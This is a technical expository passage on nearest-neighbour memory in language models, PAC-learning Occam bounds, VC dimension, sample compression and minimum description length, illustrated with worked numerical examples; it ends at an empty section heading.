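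Adding a store to a small GPT-2 model lowered its perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 but did not improve its writing, according to *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023). Three professional editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the plain model's 51% of the time. Automatic measures of quality did not improve consistently either. The store improved predictions for only 42% of words. These gains were large enough to lower perplexity overall, but in a long passage the slightly worse predictions for the other words cancelled them out. The neighbours' predictions also became vaguer as the generated text grew longer, perhaps because the system was searching with its own imperfect text.

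The store also did little for reasoning. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added stores of up to 610 million entries to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Perplexity fell whenever the store matched the subject of the text. Accuracy often rose a little on simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, but it fell on most reasoning tests, usually by less than two percentage points. Llama 2 scored 14.8% on primary-school maths problems without a store, 12.1% with a general store and 13.5% with a store of mathematics textbooks.

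Better search would not have solved the problem. Geng and colleagues also ran a test in which the right answer was always among the neighbours, and accuracy on HotpotQA still reached only 50%, up from 25%. A single neighbour can supply a missing fact, but HotpotQA questions require combining facts from different articles. For instance, one question asks for an actor who starred in one series and made a guest appearance in another. The ordinary search found actors from the first series but did not connect the two facts.

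### Storing only the errors

kNN-LM stores an answer for every example, even when the model already predicts it well. ResMem, the method of Yang and colleagues, stores only the model's errors. It has three steps:

1. Train a network as usual.
2. For each training example, subtract the network's predicted probabilities from the correct answer, which has probability 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The difference is the residual.
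3. For a new input, average the residuals of its nearest neighbours, measured by the network's own features, and add the average to the network's prediction.

Suppose the network sees a photograph of a rose and predicts poppy with probability 0.5, rose with 0.4 and other flowers with 0.1. If half the weight among the neighbours belongs to stored roses for which the network predicted these same probabilities, and the other neighbours have residuals of zero, the average residual is +0.3 for rose and −0.25 for poppy. The corrected prediction is 0.7 for rose and 0.25 for poppy.

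On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, ResMem raised the accuracy of a small network from 56.5% to 59.7%. It corrected 5.9% of the test photographs and mislabelled 2.7% that the network had labelled correctly. Many of the corrections were between similar classes, such as rose and poppy. On next-word prediction, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 40.9% for a small language model, but only from 44.8% to 45.6% for a larger one. The method cannot improve a network that already fits every training example perfectly, because all the residuals are zero.

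Yang and colleagues also proved a result for a simplified case without label noise. The true rule is a weighted sum of *d* input numbers whose weights have size 1, but the learner may only use weights of size up to *L*, which is less than 1. However many examples it gets, its error never reaches zero. When 1-NN memorises the residuals from *n* examples, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

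*d*²*L*² *n*^(−2/3) + *d*²(1 − *L*)² × (log(*n*^(1/*d*)) / *n*)^(1/*d*)

The first term comes from fitting the weighted sum and shrinks quickly. The second comes from the neighbours and shrinks very slowly when *d* is large, as usual for nearest neighbours in many dimensions. But the second term is multiplied by (1 − *L*)², which is only 0.01 when *L* = 0.9. Setting *L* = 0 gives 1-NN on its own, with the second term at full size. So the compact model makes the neighbours' error much smaller, but does not remove the curse of dimensionality.

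### The examples or the distance

These results can be read as a vindication of storing examples. Nearest neighbours are supposed to generalise poorly, yet they label ImageNet photographs almost as well as a trained classifier, match the best tree methods on tabular data and improve language models already trained on the stored text. On the opposing view, the method still relies on a compact model, which is now the trained network that supplies the distance. That network does the generalising, and the stored examples are a clumsy substitute for a last layer.

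Researchers can test the two views by keeping the learned distance and replacing the store with something smaller. On ImageNet, the linear classifier passes this test, which favours the second view. For language models, Xu, Alon and Neubig (*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, 2023) replaced a store of about 300 gigabytes with a trained matrix about 5,000 times smaller. The matrix used the same features as the store and recovered about 55% of the improvement.

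The rest of the improvement was harder to get without the store. Enlarging the matrix did not reliably help, whereas perplexity fell almost in proportion as the researchers enlarged the store from 5% to 100%. Approximate search gave a lower perplexity (19.17) than exact search (19.74), although an index can normally at best match exact search. Xu and colleagues suspect that inexact search keeps the system from relying too heavily on text the model has already seen.

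A second kind of test keeps the store of examples but uses a cruder distance. Khandelwal and colleagues mixed their model with one that counts exact matches of short word sequences in the training text, and perplexity improved by only about 0.2. They also trained a copy of the network until it had memorised the whole training text, then mixed it with the original. This improved perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store on the same validation text. So the larger gain required both the store and features from a network that generalised well.

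The store's contribution is clearest when it holds information that the network has never seen. A model trained only on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on novels and other books, and adding a store of books reduced this to 20.47. The learned distance could not have contained facts about those books. A model trained directly on the books still did better, with a perplexity of 11.89.

In another experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million words of Wikipedia and gave it a store of about 3 billion words. Its perplexity was 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model of the same size trained on all 3 billion. That seems to be the strongest evidence for storing examples, but the comparison was uneven because the store would take up about 180 gigabytes even at 64 bytes an entry, against roughly one gigabyte for the model. A fairer test would compare it with a larger network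 that uses the same total storage.

In ResMem's CIFAR-100 results, the network with stored residuals took 20.7 milliseconds per photograph and needed 15 megabytes for the stored features, plus 2.5 for the network. The next larger network took 26.2 milliseconds, but it needed only 4 megabytes in total and was more accurate.

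## Occam's razor as a theorem about learning

The experiments with learned distances don't consistently favour storing examples or replacing them with a rule, but a theorem supports compact models. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a program can learn if it can always find, in a reasonable time, a rule that fits its sample and is nearly as short as possible.

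"Learn" here has the meaning Leslie Valiant gave it in 1984, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A hidden rule from a given class labels every input without noise, and the source draws inputs independently. The user chooses a tolerable error ε and a tolerable risk δ. For any source and any hidden rule in the class, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. The sample size and running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

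### The basic bound

Suppose someone writes down a list of candidate rules before seeing any data, and the hidden rule is on it. The learner returns any rule on the list that fits all *m* examples. The learner fails only if a bad rule, meaning one with an error above ε, also fits them all.

A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives *m* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). If the list has |H| rules, the chance that at least one bad rule survives is at most |H| e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

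error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

The term ln|H| is the price of choosing the rule after seeing the data. With a single rule on the list it vanishes, and the formula becomes the usual guarantee for a rule that makes no mistakes on a test set. The table applies the formula to the 1,024 questionnaire draws, with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05):

| List of candidates | Number of rules | Error at most (rounded up) |
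|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1 | 0.3% |
| Parity over any subset of the questions | 2¹¹ | 1.1% |
| Any fixed list of about a million rules | 2²⁰ | 1.7% |
| Weighted votes of the eleven answers | at most 2¹²¹ | 8.5% |
| Every possible labelling | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 139% |

A lookup table comes from the last list, where the guarantee of at most 139% error is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. The table's actual error is about 30% if a coin toss decides each unseen form. That error falls to 5% after about 4,700 draws, but the formula guarantees 5% only after about 28,500.

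The list has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise a learner could look at the sample, write down a list containing only its own lookup table, and claim an error below 0.3%. The proof also uses only the number of rules, so it applies equally to a million long rules and a million short ones. For that reason Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, deny that the theorem alone justifies a preference for simplicity.

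Length matters because there are few short descriptions: 20 bits can name at most 2²⁰ rules. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a version that covers rules of every length at once. Each rule gets its own share of the risk δ, equal to 2^(−length). If every description marks its own end, these shares add up to at most 1, and a rule that fits the whole sample satisfies

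error ≤ (0.69 × length in bits + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

The sentence "at least six answers are yes" takes 232 bits with an end mark, so the guaranteed upper bound on the rule's error is 16%, although its true error is zero. A code designed for questionnaires would shorten the description and lower the bound without changing the rule's predictions.

When labels are noisy, even the right rule disagrees with some examples. Langford's bound then becomes the training error plus √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2*m*)). If 10% of the questionnaire labels are flipped and the learner chooses from a million rules, a rule with 10% training error has an error below about 19% on new noisy labels, compared with 10% for the best possible predictor. The extra 9 points shrink as 1/√*m*, so halving them takes four times as many examples.

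Langford also constructed learning problems in which the bound is nearly exact, so no one can improve it much without using more information about the problem. In tests with decision trees on public datasets, the bound always guaranteed an error rate below 100%. On some smaller datasets, it gave a better guarantee than holding out a fifth of the data for testing.

### Occam algorithms

Finding the shortest rule that fits a sample can take an impractical amount of computation. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the example of covering the "yes" points in a plane with as few rectangles as possible while avoiding the "no" points. This problem is NP-hard, which means no one knows a fast method for solving it and most researchers believe none exists.

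The theorem therefore applies to any rule that is short enough, even if it is not the shortest. An Occam algorithm returns a rule that fits the sample and is at most *p* × *m*^α bits long, where *m* is the sample size and α is below 1. The factor *p* may grow polynomially with the number of questions and the length of the hidden rule, but not with the sample size. The length term in Langford's formula is then at most 0.69 *p* / *m*^(1−α), which goes to zero as the sample grows.

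How fast that part shrinks depends heavily on α. With *p* = 100, bringing it down to 10% takes about 700 examples if α = 0, about 480,000 if α = 0.5 and about 3 × 10²⁸ if α = 0.9.

Storing the sample has α = 1. As Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani explain in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, a table takes *n* + 1 bits per example for *n* yes/no questions. With eleven questions that is 12*m* bits, and the formula gives 8.3, or 830%, for every sample size. (A table without duplicates stops growing once it holds every possible form. But thirty questions have over a billion possible forms, and *p* may not grow exponentially with the number of questions.)

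Kearns and Vazirani also describe an Occam algorithm for rules that require a few specific answers, such as yes to question 12, yes to question 300 and no to question 851. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the hidden rule has three conditions. The algorithm has two steps:

1. Start with all 2,000 possible conditions, one for each answer to each question, and drop every condition that some "yes" example violates. The three true conditions always survive.
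2. Pick the surviving condition that rules out the most "no" examples, set those examples aside, and repeat until none are left.

The three true conditions together rule out every "no" example, so at least one condition always rules out a third or more of those remaining. After 3 ln *m* picks, none remain. With 1,000 examples, the rule has at most 21 conditions of 11 bits each, and its error is below about 16%. With 10,000 examples, it has at most 28 conditions and an error below 2.2%. The rule may be nine times longer than necessary, but the limit on its error still falls because the sample grew tenfold while the limit on the rule's length grew by only a third.

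### Capacity, and why 1-NN has no limit

Counting the rules in a class doesn't work when there are infinitely many, as with intervals on a line, whose endpoints can be any numbers. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead measured the capacity of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

Intervals have capacity 2. For any two points, an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone, but for three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have capacity 4, and weighted votes over *n* numbers have capacity *n* + 1.

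Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable from a sample size that works for every source if and only if its capacity *d* is finite. Any learner that returns a rule from the class that fits the sample then needs at most this many examples, or (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) if that is larger:

*m* = (8*d*/ε) log₂(13/ε)

Learning an interval to within 5% error with 95% confidence takes about 2,600 examples. For weighted votes on the answers to *n* yes/no questions, the logarithm of the number of rules can grow like *n*², while the capacity grows like *n*. The capacity formula therefore gives the better guarantee once there are about a hundred questions, although counting the rules works better for eleven.

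The 1-NN rule has infinite capacity. It can store any number of different inputs with any labels, and it reproduces every label because each input is its own nearest neighbour. Therefore, no sample size is large enough for every source, which agrees with the earlier proof about grids of points.

1-NN does well on many particular sources, even though its infinite capacity rules out a guarantee that holds for all sources. On a line, for example, 1-NN changes its answer only halfway between neighbouring examples with different labels. If the hidden rule is "yes inside one interval", the sorted sample has at most one unbroken run of "yes" examples, so 1-NN also answers yes on at most one interval. It therefore always returns an interval that fits the sample, and the same 2,600 examples are enough. If the hidden rule consists of *s* separate intervals, the relevant capacity is 2*s*. Blumer and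 colleagues apply this reasoning to a learner that builds intervals directly, but it applies equally to 1-NN.

A test set can also bound a method's error on new data without any theory of capacity. In the 1998 digit experiments, nearest neighbours misclassified 5.0% of 10,000 test images. By Langford's test-set formula, the error rate on new digits from the same source is below about 6.2%, with 95% confidence.

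### When a few stored examples are enough

A learner that stores training examples can also get an Occam-style guarantee if it needs only a few of them. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced this idea, called sample compression, in 1986. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a learner that draws the smallest rectangle around the "yes" examples. At most four examples, one for each side, determine the rectangle, so those four are enough to rebuild it and recover every label in the sample.

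The proof repeats the argument about surviving rules. Suppose *d* of the *m* examples are enough to rebuild the rule. Once those *d* are chosen, the rule is fixed, and the other *m* − *d* examples act as a fresh test. The number of candidates is the number of ways to choose *d* examples from *m*, written C(*m*, *d*). Allowing for *d* itself to depend on the data adds another factor of *m*:

error ≤ (ln C(*m*, *d*) + ln *m* + ln(1/δ)) / (*m* − *d*)

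For the questionnaire, 1-NN is highly compressible when distance is the difference in the number of yes answers. If the hidden rule is majority, one stored form with five yes answers and one with six are enough to classify every form correctly. With *d* = 2 and 1,024 draws, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2.3%. Parity needs up to twelve stored forms, which raises the bound to 7.2%. Both bounds assume that someone chose the distance before seeing the 1,024 forms.

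Even with the ordinary distance, two stored forms can be enough for majority: the form with all no answers and the form with all yes answers. A form with *t* yes answers differs from the first in *t* answers and from the second in 11 − *t*, so 1-NN always gives the majority label. A sample of 1,024 examples contains both forms only about 15% of the time. When it does, storing just these two gives no errors, while storing all 1,024 examples gives an error of about 15% on new draws.

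### Condensing a stored sample

In 1968 Peter Hart proposed the condensed nearest-neighbour rule, a way to look for such subsets. It starts with one stored example and goes through the rest, adding each one that 1-NN on the current store mislabels. It repeats this until a full pass adds nothing.

On the exam data, Hart's rule first stores the student who studied for one hour and failed. It then adds the students at two, three and six hours and leaves out the one at seven. If the lucky student at two hours had failed, the rule would have stored only the students at one and six hours. A single odd label doubles the number of stored examples here, because the rule must keep both the odd example and a neighbour that limits its influence.

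Finding the smallest subset that reproduces all the labels is NP-hard. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Nisnevitch (2018), in *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors*, gave the first method with a useful guarantee on the size of the subset. They scale distances so that the largest between any two examples is 1, and define the margin γ as the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. Their method goes through the sample and keeps an example only if it is at least γ away from every example already kept. Every discarded example is therefore closer than γ to a kept one, which must have the same label.

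The number of kept examples is at most ⌈1/γ⌉^(D+1), where D measures the data's intrinsic dimension. If γ = 0.1 and D = 2, the limit is 1,000 examples, and a sample of 100,000 guarantees an error below 5.7%. If D = 5, the limit rises to a million and the same sample no longer gives a guarantee, so this method also suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Gottlieb and colleagues also proved that finding a much smaller subset is NP-hard in general.

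Gottlieb and colleagues tested several methods on forest cover records, with 2,000 training examples for each of seven forest types. For the third type, Hart's rule kept about 163 examples and was 95.3% accurate, compared with 95.7% for the full sample. For the first type, which was harder, it kept 855 examples and accuracy fell from 76.2% to 73.8%. They expected compression to improve accuracy, but it did not in any of their tests.

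The guarantee is loose in these cases. With 163 of 2,000 examples kept, the formula gives an error bound of 31%, while the measured error was under 5%. For the fourth type, about 30 examples were enough, and the formula gives a bound of about 8%.

The idea does not carry over directly to *k*-NN voting, which often misclassifies points in its own sample. Gottlieb and colleagues give an example with four stored points at the corners of a square, where only diagonally opposite corners share a label. Each corner's three nearest stored points are itself and the two adjacent corners, which have the other label, so 3-NN misclassifies all four.

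### Rewarding redundant examples

Graepel and Herbrich (2021), in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Distance-Based Classifiers*, propose a bound based on redundant examples, which are examples that the program could leave out without changing any prediction on any input. Each stored example gets a weight of −1, 0 or +1. If *r* of the *m* examples are redundant, then at least 2ʳ of the roughly 3ᵐ possible settings make the same predictions as 1-NN. Their first bound follows:

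error ≤ (*m* ln 3 − *r* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

This is weak even when almost every example is redundant, so in a second version the user can specify in advance what share of the weights should be zero.

The second theorem cannot be right as stated. When the user expects no zero weights, it implies that the error of 1-NN is at most about 69% for any source, once the sample is large. Parity over fifteen questions is a counterexample. After 6,000 random draws, 83% of all forms are unseen, and 94% of those have a stored neighbour that differs in one answer and so has the opposite label. 1-NN therefore gets about 78% of new draws wrong. The proof fails because it treats the candidates as fixed in advance, although a 1-NN rule depends on where its stored examples lie.

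The idea still works with the sample compression formula, because the *m* − *r* examples that are not redundant are enough to rebuild the 1-NN rule. For 100 examples and 95% confidence, the two formulas give similar numbers:

| Redundant examples out of 100 | Graepel and Herbrich, expecting 90% zero weights | Sample compression |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 67% | 69% |
| 90 | 38% | 42% |
| 95 | 23% | 27% |

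### From learnable to compressible

The theorems above show that a learner that compresses its sample will predict well. Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether the reverse holds, that is, whether every class with finite capacity *d* has a compression scheme whose size depends only on *d*. In 2016, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff showed that it does, but the number of stored examples in their scheme grows exponentially with *d*.

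Cai and colleagues reduced this to about *d*² log² *d*. A team of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof on its own. The scheme rebuilds the labels with a weighted vote among rules from the class, so the resulting rule may not belong to the class. Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, constructed schemes that always return a rule from the class, but their size is exponential in *d*. Sally Floyd and Manfred Warmuth's 1995 conjecture that a number of examples proportional to *d* is enough is still open.

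None of this applies to the class of all 1-NN rules, because its capacity is infinite. The results also concern only the size of the compressed sample, and finding that sample may take an impractical amount of computation.

For descriptions measured in bits, Board and Pitt (1992), in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, proved a converse that does take running time into account. It uses exception lists, which name the inputs on which a rule's answer should be reversed. Suppose 80 of the 806 stored questionnaire forms have the wrong label. The majority rule, written as a sentence, takes 224 bits, and naming each exception takes 11 bits. The rule and its exceptions together take about 1,100 bits and reproduce every stored label, while the table takes about 9,700 bits.

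A class is closed under exception lists if an algorithm can quickly combine any rule in the class with any list of exceptions to form another rule in the class. Decision trees, Boolean formulas and computer programs all have this property. For such classes, Board and Pitt proved that a PAC learner exists if and only if an Occam algorithm exists.

The construction runs any PAC learner on examples drawn at random from the *m* examples in the sample. Suppose the length of the learner's rule grows like (1/ε)ᵏ as the tolerated error ε shrinks. The construction sets ε to *m*^(−1/(*k*+1)), finds the sample points that the resulting rule gets wrong, and adds them to the rule as exceptions.

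With 10,000 examples and *k* = 3, ε is 0.1. The rule gets at most 1,000 examples wrong, and its length is proportional to 10³, or 1,000. In general, the rule and the list of examples it gets wrong both grow like *m*^(*k*/(*k*+1)), so α is below 1 and the program is an Occam algorithm. A smaller ε would shorten the list but lengthen the rule.

The exceptions make the rule fit the sample but do not help it label other inputs. The theorem therefore shows that every learnable class of this kind has a learner that compresses its data, but not whether that learner predicts better than the one it was built from.

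Board and Pitt's Occam algorithm also differed from the one Blumer and colleagues had defined in that it needed to know δ and the complexity of the hidden rule, and its output could get longer as δ got smaller. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, removed these differences. The modified algorithm uses a single guess *y* for the complexity and 1/*y* for δ, and makes *y* as large as the sample size allows, to within a factor of two. With enough examples, *y* exceeds the true complexity and 1/*y* falls below any required δ, so the algorithm needs only the sample.

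## Choosing the model that gives the shortest description

An Occam algorithm must fit its whole sample, even when some of the labels are wrong. Board and Pitt's construction does this by attaching exceptions to a rule, although the exceptions don't improve its predictions. The minimum description length (MDL) principle instead lets a rule make mistakes and charges for them. For each candidate, add up

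L(model) + L(data given model)

where L is a length in bits, and choose the candidate with the smallest total. A more complicated model takes longer to describe, while a model that fits badly leaves more of the data to describe.

Chris Wallace and David Boulton published a version of this idea, minimum message length, in 1968, and Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978. According to Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Rissanen worked mostly independently. Wallace's codes keep the message short on average, given the user's beliefs about which models are likely, while Rissanen's codes stay close to the best achievable length whatever the data are.

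### Sending the labels

Suppose a sender has the 1,024 completed questionnaires with their labels, and a receiver has the same forms without labels. They agreed on a code before either saw any labels, and now the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. Even if the sender had to transmit the forms too, a fixed code for them would add the same number of bits to every model's total, so it would not affect the choice of model.

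Without label noise, the sender can transmit one bit for each of the 806 different forms, 806 bits in total. If the sender and receiver have agreed on a numbered list of about a million rules that includes the majority rule, the sender can instead transmit that rule's number, which takes 20 bits.

Now suppose that 5% of the labels are flipped at random. Two copies of a form can have different labels, so a plain message takes all 1,024 bits. The majority rule still takes 20 bits, but the sender must also identify the labels that differ from its predictions. The number of extra bits this takes can be calculated from the link between code lengths and probabilities.

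### Why a probability is a code length

A receiver has to know where each codeword ends. One way to ensure this is to let no codeword be the beginning of another, as with 0 for *a*, 10 for *b* and 11 for *c*. A random string of coin tosses begins with 0 half the time, and with 10 and 11 a quarter of the time each. In general, it begins with a given codeword of length L with probability 2^(−L). It can't begin with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Every such code therefore defines a set of probabilities.

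Conversely, for any set of probabilities P, there is a code that uses −log₂ P(*x*) bits for message *x*, rounded up to a whole number. The sender can encode all 1,024 labels as a single message, so the rounding adds less than one bit in total.

If each label agrees with the majority rule with probability 0.95, an agreement takes −log₂ 0.95 = 0.074 bits to encode and an exception takes −log₂ 0.05 = 4.32 bits. The average is 0.286 bits per label, or about 293 bits for the whole sample. With 20 bits for the rule, the total is about 313 bits.

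This assumes that the receiver knows the noise rate. If not, the sender can first transmit the number of exceptions and then specify which labels they are. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, use a code of this kind to specify which variables a model includes. For *k* exceptions among *n* labels it takes

log₂(*n* + 1) + log₂ C(*n*, *k*)

bits, where C(*n*, *k*) again counts the possible choices. With 51 exceptions that is 10 + 288 bits, and the total rises to only 318.

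Chance alone would almost never produce a saving this large. If the code is fixed in advance, it can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−*k*) of all possible label sequences by more than *k* bits. If the labels came from coin tosses, fewer than one sample in a million would be shortened by more than 20 bits, whereas the majority rule saves about 700. The error bound for short rules uses a similar counting argument.

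### Pattern and noise

The table compares four ways to transmit the noisy labels, each with a noise rate that suits it.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the labels, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| The label is the answer to question 1 | 20 | 988 | 1,008 |
| Majority | 20 | 293 | 313 |
| Majority, with 31 forms as built-in exceptions | 361 | 142 | 503 |

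The answer to question 1 agrees with 61% of the noisy labels, which hardly shortens the message. In the last row, the model has grown to fit errors. It includes an exception for each mislabelled form that the sample contains only once. (About 20 other wrong labels belong to forms that appear more than once, usually next to a copy with the right label, so no rule can fit them all.)

Naming a form takes 11 bits, and each exception turned into an agreement saves only about 4.2 bits. Building an exception into the model therefore shortens the total description only if the same form has appeared at least three times with the unexpected label. That many appearances would be a good reason to think the form really is an exception.

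The shortest message divides the sample into 20 bits of pattern and 293 bits of noise. Grünwald explains that in Rissanen's philosophy, noise is whatever remains to be encoded once the model is known, and a better model may always turn some of it into pattern. For example, if a clerk had mislabelled every twentieth form, a short addition to the rule would replace nearly all of the 293 bits.

### One code for a whole family of rules

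The weakness of this method is that L(model) depends on how the model is encoded. The majority rule takes 20 bits as a number on a list and 224 bits as an English sentence, and a different list could make another rule shorter to describe. Grünwald calls the two-part method "crude" MDL for this reason. The modern version uses one code for a whole family of rules instead of describing individual rules. This code is designed to give the data a short description whenever some rule in the family fits them well.

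The standard way to build such a code is to take the probability that each possible data set gets from the family member that fits it best, and divide it by the sum of these probabilities over all possible data sets. The logarithm of that sum is the family's complexity.

For example, suppose there are only two labels, and the family contains every fixed probability of yes. The best member for yes-yes gives that sequence probability 1, and the same holds for no-no. The best member for yes-no or no-yes sets the probability of yes to one half, which gives the sequence probability 1/4. The sum is 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5, so the complexity is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. Dividing by this sum gives yes-yes a probability of 0.4, or 1.3 bits, and yes-no a probability of 0.1, or 3.3 bits. A fair coin model uses 2 bits for every sequence, so the flexible family gives a shorter description when the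 labels match and a longer one when they differ.

Complexity grows slowly with the sample size *n*. In well-behaved families, each adjustable number adds about ½ log₂ *n* bits, or 5 bits for 1,024 examples. But families with the same number of adjustable numbers can differ in complexity. Grünwald describes two formulas for how bright a light of a given intensity looks, Fechner's *a* ln(*x* + *b*) and Stevens' *a x*ᵇ. Researchers generated small samples from Fechner's formula with random errors and fitted both formulas to them. Stevens' formula fitted better in 67% of cases, although it was the wrong one. It can fit more patterns, so it has a higher complexity, and modern MDL prefers Fechner's formula when both fit equally well.

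This removes the arbitrary choice of code when there are a few families to compare and each has a finite complexity. With infinitely many families, the user still has to favour some of them.

### Coding one prediction at a time

A code can also come directly from predictions. Suppose the receiver decodes the labels in order and, before each one, computes a probability for it from the labels already decoded. The sender runs the same program, so both sides know the probability, and the total length is

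Σᵢ −log₂ P(label *i*, given the earlier labels)

Grünwald and Roos emphasise that every method of making such predictions defines a code, and vice versa. The procedure resembles testing on held-out data, because the program has to predict each label before seeing it. If the program confidently predicts the wrong label, encoding the correct one takes many bits, and a label given zero probability would take infinitely many.

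The noise rate in the questionnaire can be learned this way too. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule estimates the probability of an exception as (exceptions so far + 1) / (labels so far + 2), which starts at one half and changes with each label. With 51 exceptions, the total is 298 bits, exactly the same as for stating their number and positions.

This gives a lazy learner a code length as well. In a two-part code, a nearest-neighbour method would have to transmit its stored labels as the model, which takes 806 bits and saves nothing. With prediction-by-prediction coding, it can use each label to predict later ones. Suppose it gives the closest form's label a probability of 3/4, and the labels contain no noise. Averaged over random samples, the results for the 806 different forms are:

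| Hidden rule | Wrong predictions by 1-NN | Bits with 1-NN | Bits as a table | Bits as a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | about 203 | 656 | 806 | 20 |
| Parity | about 660 | 1,381 | 806 | 20 |

Nearest neighbours compress the majority labels because neighbours usually agree. On parity they do far worse than a table. If the program used Laplace's rule to estimate how often the closest form is right, it would soon give the opposite label the higher probability, and the parity labels would take only about 555 bits. Like the two-answer vote on parity, this works only because the sample covers much of the space.

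### The Bayesian Occam effect

A Bayesian learner can use the list of a million rules without naming one. It gives each rule a weight of 2^(−20) and drops a rule as soon as a label contradicts it. The probability it assigns to all 806 noiseless labels together is the total weight of the rules that fit them, which is at least 2^(−20) because the majority rule is one of them. The code length is therefore at most 20 bits, most of which go to the first few dozen labels, while some wrong rules still fit.

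The same calculation can compare families, such as the short list and a family that contains every possible labelling. The larger family gives each sequence of 806 labels a probability of 2^(−806). If the two families start out equally likely and the labels follow the majority rule, the short list becomes at least 2^786 times more likely than the larger family. If the labels were coin tosses, the short list would almost certainly give them a probability of zero, and the larger family would be more likely.

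David MacKay made this argument well known in machine learning in the early 1990s. The probabilities that a model family assigns to all possible data sets must sum to 1, so a flexible family spreads its probability thinly over many of them. A simpler family that also accounts for the data usually gives them a higher probability, so no separate penalty for complexity is needed.

Grünwald and Roos note that the argument works for any distribution that adds up to 1, including the normalised best fits of modern MDL, which need not come from a Bayesian calculation. A Bayesian who gives a rule a high weight thinks it is probably true, but someone using MDL may only hope that it will predict reasonably well from a small sample.

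### A list of every program

The list of rules could in principle include everything a computer can do. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits:

- The first repeats 0001 over and over, and a one-line program can print it.
- The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it.
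- The third has four times as many zeros as ones but no other pattern, and a program can compress it to about 7,200 bits.

The length depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant. If a Python program prints a string, then so does a C program that consists of a Python interpreter followed by the Python program. Switching languages therefore adds at most the length of an interpreter, whatever the string. This hardly matters for a gigabyte of text, but an interpreter could be far longer than 806 labels, so the choice of language could determine which model gives the shortest description.

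No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. Someone could add a few lines that go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The new program, perhaps 12,000 bits long, would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a method of prediction in 1964. Each program gets a weight of 2^(−length), and the probability of a string *x* is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*:

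M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*), over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

The predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(*x* followed by 1) / M(*x*). As with the million rules, if a 500-bit program generates the sequence, the total log loss of the predictions is at most 500 bits, however long the sequence gets. M is uncomputable too, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever print another symbol.

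Practical MDL uses more limited languages in which a program can find the shortest description, or at least a short one. But these languages cannot express every pattern, so it misses some.

### When no candidate is right

MDL can fail when every model is wrong, although Rissanen intended it to be useful even then. Peter Grünwald and John Langford showed in 2007 that, when there are infinitely many models and all are wrong, MDL can keep selecting a poor one however much data it has, even though a better one is available. According to Grünwald and Roos, later work found the same problem in ordinary linear regression and on some real data. With a finite list of models, MDL eventually finds the best one, but it may choose very bad ones even with fairly large samples.

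This can happen, for example, when each form has thirty questions, so that the 1,024 forms are almost certainly all different. Suppose a fifth of all forms are visibly borderline and a quarter of their labels are wrong, while all other labels are right. The correct rule then disagrees with about 5% of the labels, but the code treats mistakes as equally likely on every form.

As before, the description using the correct rule takes about 318 bits, including the number and positions of the exceptions. A second model follows the correct rule on clear forms but stores a separate label for each of the 205 borderline forms in the sample. Its description takes 20 bits for the rule, 205 for the stored labels and 10 to state that there are no exceptions, or 235 in total, so MDL selects it. The second model's labels for new borderline forms are only guesses, so it gets 10% of new labels wrong, compared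 with 5% for the correct rule. More data do not help, because the correct rule's description grows by 0.286 bits per example and the second model's by only 0.2.

The list included the correct rule but not the correct description of the noise. If the code counted exceptions separately for clear and borderline forms, the correct rule would give the shortest description, at about 199 bits.

When the list contains the true source, including its noise, the probability that a given rival provides a description at least *k* bits shorter is at most 2^(−*k*). This guarantee does not extend to the best of several wrong models. Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen proposed giving the data less weight than the model. If each bit of data counts only half, the weighted total in the example is 169 for the correct rule and 230 for the rival. Choosing the weight requires an additional procedure, since neither standard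 MDL nor standard Bayesian inference can learn it from the data.

### Solving puzzles by compressing them

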